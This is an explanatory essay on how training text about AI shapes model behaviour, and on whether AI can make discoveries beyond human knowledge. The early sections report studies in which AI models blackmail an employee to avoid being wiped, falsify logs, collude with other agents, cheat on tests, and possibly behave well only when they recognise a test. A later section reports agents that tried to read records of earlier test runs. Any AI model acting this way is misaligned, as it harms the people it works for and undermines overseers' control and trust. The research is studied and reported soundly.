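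The order did not hold in conversation. On most of the chat tests, including real ChatGPT conversations likely to draw out deception, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. The exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the version given the good documents behaved better, and a set of difficult dilemmas in fields such as health and law, where the version given the bad documents did better. On every chat test, both versions did at least as well as the one without extra documents.

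In the agent tests, the models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding tasks that had no honest solution. The version with good AIs did best on two tests, about falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, and worst on one about checking long documents. The average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the topic of misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which would help it learn good conduct during reinforcement learning. A less reassuring possibility is that models trained on many stories about AIs facing moral tests are better at recognising a test, and behave well for that reason.

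### Blackmail and Claude's constitution

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Anthropic's work to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models. In one test, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI. The models often threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

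The team trained models on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. It then trained them on a small set of ordinary chat transcripts. With a large, carefully made collection of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories did not target blackmail, and many of the later ones were about ordinary difficult conversations.

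The improvement also survived further training. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, versions trained on the constitution documents stayed ahead throughout reinforcement learning. However, the tasks in that run were designed to teach harmlessness. OpenAI's run rewarded mathematics and coding, so it did not directly reward the model for keeping any good habits it had picked up.

Kutasov and colleagues believe that the blackmail came from the pretraining data. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. The researchers think that when it had to manage an email account, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations it had learned in pretraining. They consider science fiction the most likely source of those expectations.

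A related experiment supports part of this account. In a scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI was given a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior partly to the name Claude, while leaving the model to predict worse behavior from AIs in general.

The link to science fiction remains a hypothesis, though. Nobody has removed science fiction from Claude's corpus to see whether the blackmail stops. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but this doesn't show that bad stories caused it, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues can't isolate the effect of science fiction either, because it also removed news, safety research and technical papers. Many of the terms that most often triggered the filter were technical, such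 as "machine learning" and "neural networks".

Faulty rewards may also have caused the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues discount this explanation, partly because misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning even in a model that had not trained on the documents. But that run used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the decline is weak evidence about whether training for coding and other skills had contributed to the misbehaviour.

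### Why did the three studies get different results?

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini | Claude models of the Sonnet and Haiku types |
| Added text | 5.5 billion tokens about good or bad AIs | 340 million tokens from the same source | Up to about 350 million tokens on Claude's constitution and good AIs |
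| Later training | Examples and ranked pairs of answers, some about safety | Reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, without safety training | Ordinary chats; in a separate experiment, reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
| Main test | Choice between two actions | The same questions, chats and agent tasks | Blackmail and similar scenarios |
| Result | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% with good AIs | Gap on the questions, no consistent gap in chats, none on average in agent tasks | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |

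The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. The blackmail test was one of the few in which OpenAI's model clearly behaved better after training on text about good AIs, and it was also Anthropic's main test. Anthropic did not run OpenAI's coding and document-checking tasks, and its method might have done no better on them than OpenAI's.

Another difference is that OpenAI's documents mostly describe what an AI did in one particular situation and why, while Anthropic's explain a whole set of principles in many formats. Other experiments suggest that explanations matter. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI refused temptations very similar to those in their tests. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%.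 Training instead on conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas cut the rate to about 1% with only 3 million tokens.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification, which sets out the rules and values that developers want a model to follow, and then gave the models identical fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values, as the Bayesian account of fine-tuning would predict.

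Fiction gave inconsistent results. Tice and colleagues tried midtraining on 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents written to match the test questions. Most of the words in a novel describe scenery, plot and other characters, so few show how the AI makes decisions. Anthropic's stories narrated the AI's reasoning and feelings, and its models may have been better at applying a story's lesson to a different situation.

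Later training can also cancel the effect of the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships. They trained a model on 190 million tokens, half of them ordinary text and half about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, this fell to 13%.

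The second model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the first, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change. In another experiment, the team trained models with reinforcement learning instead of examples. For models that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 points, compared with 34 points with examples. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit. This resembles OpenAI's result, in which the documents left a trace that hardly affected how the model acted as an agent.

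The documents were also a poor substitute for examples of the desired behaviour. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses but never showed an AI following them.

Size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Baines and colleagues found the same sensitivity to a few conflicting examples in models with 12 billion to 110 billion weights. But OpenAI's model behaved much better from the start than the small models of Tice and colleagues, so it had less room to improve on the two-option questions. Baines and colleagues also note that their methods may differ from the unpublished methods of leading companies.

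Another possible cause is the timing of the documents. OpenAI added them after pretraining, and Tice and colleagues had found that late additions gave most of the benefit. After post-training, their models trained on documents about good AIs only in the last billion tokens did about as well as those trained on such documents throughout, at 9% each.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion. They inserted short comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the text in light of a constitution. Models with 3 billion weights that saw these comments from the beginning followed the constitution better and made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Models that saw them only at the end of pretraining made no safer choices in the dilemmas than models that never saw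 them. The advantage of early comments over late ones in the dilemmas was 19 points in the larger of two experiments and about 4 points in the smaller.

The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of text. A comment in the assistant's own voice lets the model practice being that character in many contexts, while an article about an AI only describes a character. Comments added late in training were enough to help the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the later fine-tuning examples did not match the character in the comments.

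### Do models return to their pretrained behaviour?

Some researchers think that pretraining has a lasting pull on a model, even after post-training has changed its behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They compare a model's datasets to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the stiffer springs stretch less, and in this comparison a larger dataset is a stiffer spring:

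$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

Here *F* is the disturbance from further training, |*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i*, and the last term is how much further the model's probabilities move away from those in that dataset. If pretraining used 500 billion tokens and post-training 4 billion, the same disturbance should damage the model's fit to the post-training data about 125 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The theory gives only rough proportions and depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

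To test for resistance to change, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at several points during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Moving backward was easier in every comparison. In one, a Llama 2 model had a training loss of 0.16 when moving backward and 0.20 when moving forward.

The team also looked for rebound, a rapid return after a disturbance. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers deteriorated fastest at first. The initial drop was also faster in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. If this trend continued, an AGI would be especially hard to change after pretraining.

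However, the second round of fine-tuning taught the models to be unsafe, so their decline is not clear evidence that they were reverting to behaviour learned in pretraining. A model that starts with a higher safety score also has further to fall. A more informative test is to continue training on something harmless and see whether the old behaviour comes back.

Tice and colleagues did this twice, with different results. In the early version of their study, they continued training their models on about 120 million tokens of Python problems and multiple-choice questions. The models pretrained on the normal corpus, or on one with added text about badly behaved AIs, largely lost what they had gained from post-training. In the later version, they trained new models on 728 million tokens of similar material, and none drifted back toward their earlier behavior. The larger test is evidence against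 elasticity as a general law, though elasticity may depend on details of post-training that nobody has identified yet.

A model can also fall back on pretrained behaviour without any further training, in situations that post-training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened in the blackmail test. They responded by making the safety training more varied and by changing the model's initial expectations of how AIs behave.

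### Should developers remove writing about AI risk?

If stories and warnings about dangerous AI make models more dangerous, the obvious remedy is to remove them from the training data. Turner urged researchers to test such remedies, and urged leading labs to act quickly if the tests confirmed the effect. One commenter on Turner's essay argued that people who write about misaligned AI should also try to keep their websites out of training data.

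The experiments only modestly support filtering. Before post-training, it lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, but adding good examples to the unfiltered corpus lowered it to 9%. Doing both lowered it to 4%. After post-training, the models trained with good examples made misaligned choices 7% of the time with filtering and 9% without it, a small improvement for removing almost a tenth of the corpus.

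Filtering also removes knowledge that a model may need. In a reply to readers of the early version, one of the researchers predicted that a model without text about misalignment would become much worse at reasoning about AI. It would then be poor at assisting with safety research and at advising policymakers deciding whether to allow a superintelligence. There was a hint of this in the study, where the filtered model's answers on a personality test moved closer to random, probably because it had little idea of how an AI should behave.

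A commenter called Jozdien raised a further objection. A model that has learned nothing about reward hacking, or cheating the scoring, may try it less often. But if it stumbles on a hack and earns a reward, it has no context for interpreting what it did, and may learn a broader lesson about what kind of AI it is. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that supports the value of context. Documents that broke the association between reward hacking and other bad behaviour stopped reward hacking from leading to that behaviour.

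Critics of filtering also doubt that ignorance would last. The commenter Raemon expected a system with superhuman abilities to rediscover deception on its own, and wanted AIs that could help with safety to understand how safety can fail. Turner replied that this missed the point, because a model can know about deception without having learned that AIs like itself deceive. The two positions are compatible if developers keep the warnings and add many examples of AIs that understand the danger and act well. Many of the documents that Tice and colleagues added describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it.

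A narrower filter might still be worthwhile. Tice and colleagues mention detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. A model trained without these descriptions would lose little of its general understanding of AI risk.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, asked Turner to explicitly reject the conclusion that researchers should stop writing about AI risk. Turner added a note that begins "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations", and also doubted that self-censorship could matter among trillions of other tokens. Another commenter, Martin Randall, pointed out that if human writing can produce a misaligned AI, developers need to know this, and they can only learn it if someone writes about it. The experiments also suggest that developers can have more effect by adding text to the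 training data than authors can by not writing about AI risk.

### Expectations about superhuman AI

An AGI might expect itself to behave worse than today's assistants expect to. *Alignment midtraining for animals* relays a concern that the problem could become far worse once models see themselves as superhuman AIs. A model that thinks of itself as a chatbot can draw on many descriptions of ordinary, helpful chatbots. But no general superhuman AIs exist, so writing about them consists largely of fiction, forecasts and warnings.

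None of the three studies tested this directly, but researchers could adapt the experiment in which Anthropic changed the AI's name. They could give a model the same scenarios twice, changing only whether they describe the AI as an office assistant or a superintelligence. If it blackmailed more often as a superintelligence, its expectations about such systems would probably be part of the cause. If the description made no difference, and the rate rose only when blackmail was more useful for the AI's goal, the rival explanation would look stronger, and better stories about AI would be less likely to help.

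## Can a system trained on human knowledge find what no human has found?

A language model learns by imitating what people have written, so it may seem that it could never know more than they did. For one kind of imitator this is a theorem. Suppose *k* experts answer questions, and a model learns to give each answer exactly as often as the experts gave it. Its average score *R* is then the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best one:

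$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

If three experts are right 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, a model that imitates all three perfectly is right 60% of the time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this result and then shows how a model can do better. The paper defines transcendence as a model outperforming every person whose data it learned from.

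The theorem holds only if the model picks its answers at random in the proportions it has learned, each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and nobody checks the answers. Real systems can violate all of these conditions.

### Averaging out mistakes

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. But if the judges all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

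Always choosing a model's most likely answer is in effect such a vote, and it can also exaggerate a stereotype. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on chess, using games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, each on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the moves, written as text, and not the rules.

When the program almost always chose the likeliest move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. That is 500 points above the lower cap, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to take about 95% of the game points. When the program drew moves at random from the learned probabilities, the advantage disappeared, as the theorem predicts. The gain from choosing the likeliest move came mostly from large improvements in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly lose through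 occasional blunders, and that different players blunder in different places.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger players, which suggests that their remaining mistakes were more alike. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated one who makes random errors, but random errors don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Removing errors in this way works like a vote, so it can't produce an answer that hardly any of the voters gave. The researchers add that it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

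### Combining what different people know

Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, and they are more often right about it. A model that learns who writes about what can therefore give the lawyers' answers on law and the cryptographers' answers on encryption, outperforming any one of them across both subjects. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model got nearly all the facts right.

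In another experiment in this invented world, 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts, yet the model answered more than 80% correctly. For a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave wrong answers scattered over many alternatives, so the right answer still got the most votes.

In both experiments, at least some experts already knew each answer. A model goes further when it combines facts that no single person knows. One expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that person was born, but neither could say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 examples of linked pairs in which one expert knew both parts. On new pairs that no expert could have linked, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies.

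Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering. Each step was then a fact that one of the experts knew, so the model only had to recall two facts in order. This suggests that a model that knows a lot may fail to connect what it knows unless it reasons step by step.

People have made discoveries by combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to unusually thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. The two groups of researchers hardly read each other's work. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. A model trained on the whole medical literature could look for such connections across far more papers than any person could read. Still,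 Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the experts had.

### Searching with a checker

A majority vote discards an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts, but a checker can recognise it and keep it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a valid proof of some theorem. The probability that at least one of 50,000 independent attempts succeeds is

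$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.993$$

A program that can verify proofs will pick out the valid one among a model's attempts, and that proof may be one that no person has ever written. Reinforcement learning can then train the model on its successes, which makes it more likely to find similar proofs and makes harder ones possible.

The best-known early demonstration came from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo program first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo chose a move that it estimated a human would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The move turned out to be strong, though commentators at first thought it might be a mistake.

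AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and after three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues also trained a network on human games for comparison. That network predicted professional players' moves better but lost to the self-taught one.

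In each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gave every move *a* a probability *p* and estimated the likely result of the game, *v*. A search then tried out possible continuations and produced improved probabilities, *π*. Once the game had ended with a result *z*, the training program reduced this loss (which leaves out a term that keeps the weights small):

$$\text{loss} = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

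The second part closely resembles a language model's prediction loss. The main difference is that the target comes from the system's own search rather than from a human author. Each round of search produced a target slightly better than the network's own output, and the network was trained to match it.

Silver and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton expect AI in general to follow this path. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that future agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from the results of their own actions. According to *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025), Silver and Sutton believe AI has nearly exhausted what it can learn from human data in fields such as science and programming. One of their examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated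 about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Results in mathematics can be almost as clear as in Go, because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. But a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion, so a system also needs some sense of which steps are promising, and today's models get much of that from human mathematics.

### What AI found in 2026

The first of three major results concerned a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Among *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid with one-unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs. On a finer grid where one unit equals √65 steps, each point far from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². That gives about 8*n* pairs. Larger grids allow even better choices than 65, but the number of pairs still grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős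 conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and offered $500 for a disproof, according to The Decoder.

In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1 + *ε*, for a fixed *ε* above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then raised *ε* to more than 0.014. With an exponent of 1.014, *n* must grow by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹ before the number of pairs per point doubles, so nobody could have found the pattern by drawing points.

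People contributed the question and most of the ideas used to answer it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, presents a shorter proof that the nine mathematicians checked themselves. They trace its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to three earlier pieces of work by number theorists. The MAA, an American mathematical association, credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. The model thus combined existing ideas in a way that nobody had managed in 80 years. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt, one of the nine, called it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself.

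In October a proof refuted two assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points. The best general methods took roughly *n*² and *n*³ steps, and researchers assumed that no method could lower these exponents. They used these assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster solution either.

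*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This has no practical use yet. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra costs. But the result refutes assumptions that many other arguments rely on. According to Virginia Vassilevska Williams's note on the write-up (October 2026), an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. People had also defined the problems and spent decades working out what would follow if the assumptions were true.

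The third result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a function called the zeta function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for this number is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

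*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. The human contribution continued during the search. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People had also built Lean, which checked the proof, and much of its library of proven mathematics.

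The first two results contradicted what specialists had assumed, so a vote among experts would probably have given the wrong answer. Averaging out errors therefore can't explain these results. The models had to find a rare argument that would hold up when checked.

### Can a system invent new concepts?

Mathematicians had already stated all three problems precisely. Some researchers think the hardest part of discovery comes earlier, when someone invents the concepts needed to state a problem. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes this case for physics. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind and helped to build AlphaProof, is not a sceptic of AI mathematics.

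Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions from premises, induction finds patterns in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the creative leap to new premises that abduction requires.

The main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In the early 20th century, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. The one known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that adjusts its theory to reduce prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Adding Vulcan would also have seemed simpler than curving space and time. Vulcan was a reasonable guess because astronomers had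 discovered Neptune in 1846 by explaining oddities in Uranus's orbit the same way.

Einstein began instead by imagining how it would feel to fall from a roof. A falling person feels no weight, which suggested to him in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. He then spent years looking for equations to match. In 1912 and 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right ones but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, and he didn't complete the theory until November 1915. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly do this later work if given Einstein's premises, but argues that to find the premises, a system would need a simulated physical world in which it could act, for example by cutting the cable of an imaginary lift.

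This argument rests on one historical case, and no experiment yet shows that language models can't make such a leap. Researchers have proposed testing this with models whose physics training data stops at an earlier date. The corpus contains many descriptions of falling, so a model has some material to work from. Zahavy also accepts that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light, and says only that resolving it is harder.

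Physicists have also reached some new concepts mainly through mathematics. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reviews eight such episodes in particle physics and finds that four began with a theoretical requirement rather than a measurement. One of the four is the Higgs boson. Without it, or something similar at energies below about a trillion electronvolts, the calculated probability of certain particle collisions would eventually exceed 100%. Experimenters used this limit to decide what to build, and they found the particle in 2012. A system that can prove difficult theorems might be able to make discoveries of this kind, but it would need to formulate the physical theory as well as the proof. According to the paper, no known discovery system includes a formal theory of physics.

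### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers cannonballs and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. A model trained from scratch on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

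The team then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law, but the predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass, so distance had no effect on gravity. Models they trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. One could often identify the legal moves even when it had reconstructed the board incorrectly.

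Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model started with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added random noise during training so that small errors wouldn't accumulate. Their model learned the shape of each ellipse, as Kepler had, but still didn't learn the precise form of the force.

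The model learned the force only when they also limited it to the two most recent positions. Newton's law explains why this helps. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position *r* is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2, \qquad a_t = -GM\,\frac{r_t}{|r_t|^3}$$

Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last step, which gives the first two terms. The last term is the sun's pull. Two positions aren't enough to draw an ellipse directly, so the model had to calculate the sun's pull.

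With only two positions, the researchers could read the force from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, while the dimensions of the ellipse became almost perfectly readable.

This reply partly answers Vafa and colleagues, since it shows that the same general type of network can represent Newton's force. But it also strengthens their main point. The version that had learned ellipses made better long-range predictions, so a developer who judged the models only by their predictions would have kept Kepler's account and discarded Newton's. The researchers chose the two-position limit because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they had to know what force was to look for it. A system facing an unknown law would have neither piece of knowledge.

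Both studies used small models that learned only from coordinates, so they are weak evidence about what a leading language model could work out if it had time to reason and could run experiments. But they show that a model can predict accurately, which is the goal of pretraining, without learning the deeper law.

### Reasoning or recognition?

A model may appear to understand a scientific breakthrough because it has read about it many times. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a test in which a language model with 20 billion weights had to choose between two explanations, one that rethought the basic concepts and one that kept the old ones. For instance, distant supernovae are fainter than expected, either because dark energy is speeding up the expansion of the universe or because grey dust dims their light. A model that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

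| Episode | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and fit to the data hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A new kind of crystal or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two cases the researchers constructed | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

When the researchers hid the names, the model did no better than guessing overall. Relativity was the exception, probably because its characteristic formula is recognizable even when the symbols are renamed. The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging.

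The constructed cases complicate this conclusion, because the model's accuracy also fell sharply on them when the names were removed, even though it could hardly have remembered these cases from history books. Meaningful names help a reader understand a problem as well as recognise it, and a physicist might also struggle with a page of arbitrary labels. A fairer test would remove the clues that let the model recognise a problem while keeping the problem's meaning. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues propose a test like this in *AInstein*, restating landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without their technical terms.

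Researchers can also rule out recall by testing an AI in a world with invented laws of nature. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research-funding agency ARIA, describes five virtual worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. An AI system called Albert could use simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. It repeatedly proposed hypotheses, chose an experiment and studied the result. ARIA tried several language models in Albert and kept the best of three runs for each.

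With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash it found every rule in a world about cause and effect. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months. ARIA didn't deduct points for wrong rules, so the scores somewhat overstate how well the agents did. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts, so ARIA had to isolate each run.

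The model couldn't have memorised these rules, so the results count against the view that language models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read. But ARIA's staff had chosen the instruments, which determined what could be measured. By contrast, no instrument in Einstein's time had been built to measure the curvature of space and time.

### Which objections do the 2026 results answer?

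The results refute the claim that a system trained on human writing can't go beyond human knowledge. No corpus contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude could not have recalled one. The results also weaken the common criticism that models can't contradict accepted opinion, since two of the three did. However, the alternative to a conjecture is clear from its statement. Anyone who reads Erdős's conjecture can wonder whether it is false, while nobody in 1907 had a list of possible theories that included curved space and time.

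People had also judged which problems were important. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* said that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come on problems Erdős posed. He left thousands, many of them short and exact. A system that answers such questions better than any mathematician might still be poor at deciding which questions are worth asking.

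Zahavy's argument still partly holds. Zahavy accepts that AI can prove theorems and applies the argument mainly to the physical sciences, so a mathematical proof doesn't contradict it. But a long proof can require new definitions and intermediate ideas, and the boundary between deduction and invention is less sharp than the argument suggests. Mathematicians must study Claude's proof before they can judge whether it contains ideas of lasting value. The first version had 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line per second. A version posted on 25 November had 76,000, according to Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

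These results do least to answer the objection about work that no program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The three mathematical results fit this pattern, because a computer or an expert can check a proof however it was found. A proof checker can also examine 50,000 attempts, but nobody can run 50,000 three-year clinical trials. Simulations can speed up the search for a drug, but only to the extent that they match how real bodies respond.

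For open-ended work, such as judging whether a new concept is fruitful, developers can replace the checker with a reward model trained on people's ratings. The reward model may give a good idea a low score if those people would have found it absurd. Training a system on these scores could then pull it back toward accepted opinion just when it had found something new. An AGI with this weakness might settle many famous conjectures but contribute few new concepts. If an AI introduced a concept without anyone having posed the question, and scientists then found it useful in problems the AI had never seen, that would be strong evidence against such a limit.

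## What do models trained only on old texts show?

A vintage model is a language model trained only on texts from before a chosen date. Almost every other language model learns from the web, either directly or through text that web-trained models wrote, so researchers can't easily tell which of its traits come from human language in general and which from the web. Training the same kind of network on old books can help separate the two because it changes only the corpus. Vintage models may also help settle whether AI can make discoveries. If a model whose corpus ends in 1930 described a transistor, it couldn't be recalling something it had read, provided no later text had got into the corpus.

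### talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest vintage model they know of. talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, in books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computing, on web pages from the FineWeb collection.

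The twin did better on average. The two models scored about the same on tests of language and numeracy, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Some of this is unavoidable, since books from 1930 don't cover later events such as the moon landing. When the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved. The team suspects that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. A network therefore seems to learn grammar and simple arithmetic about as well from a large library of old print as from the web.

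Programming is a harder test, because talkie's corpus is older than the digital computer. The team put a few short Python functions in the prompt as examples and asked for a new one. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. This is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would pass 63% of the time. Even so, vintage models solved far fewer problems than web-trained ones, whose corpora contain code. Their scores rose slowly with model size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. talkie produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. With 100 attempts, though, a model could also find that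 edit by trying different small changes.

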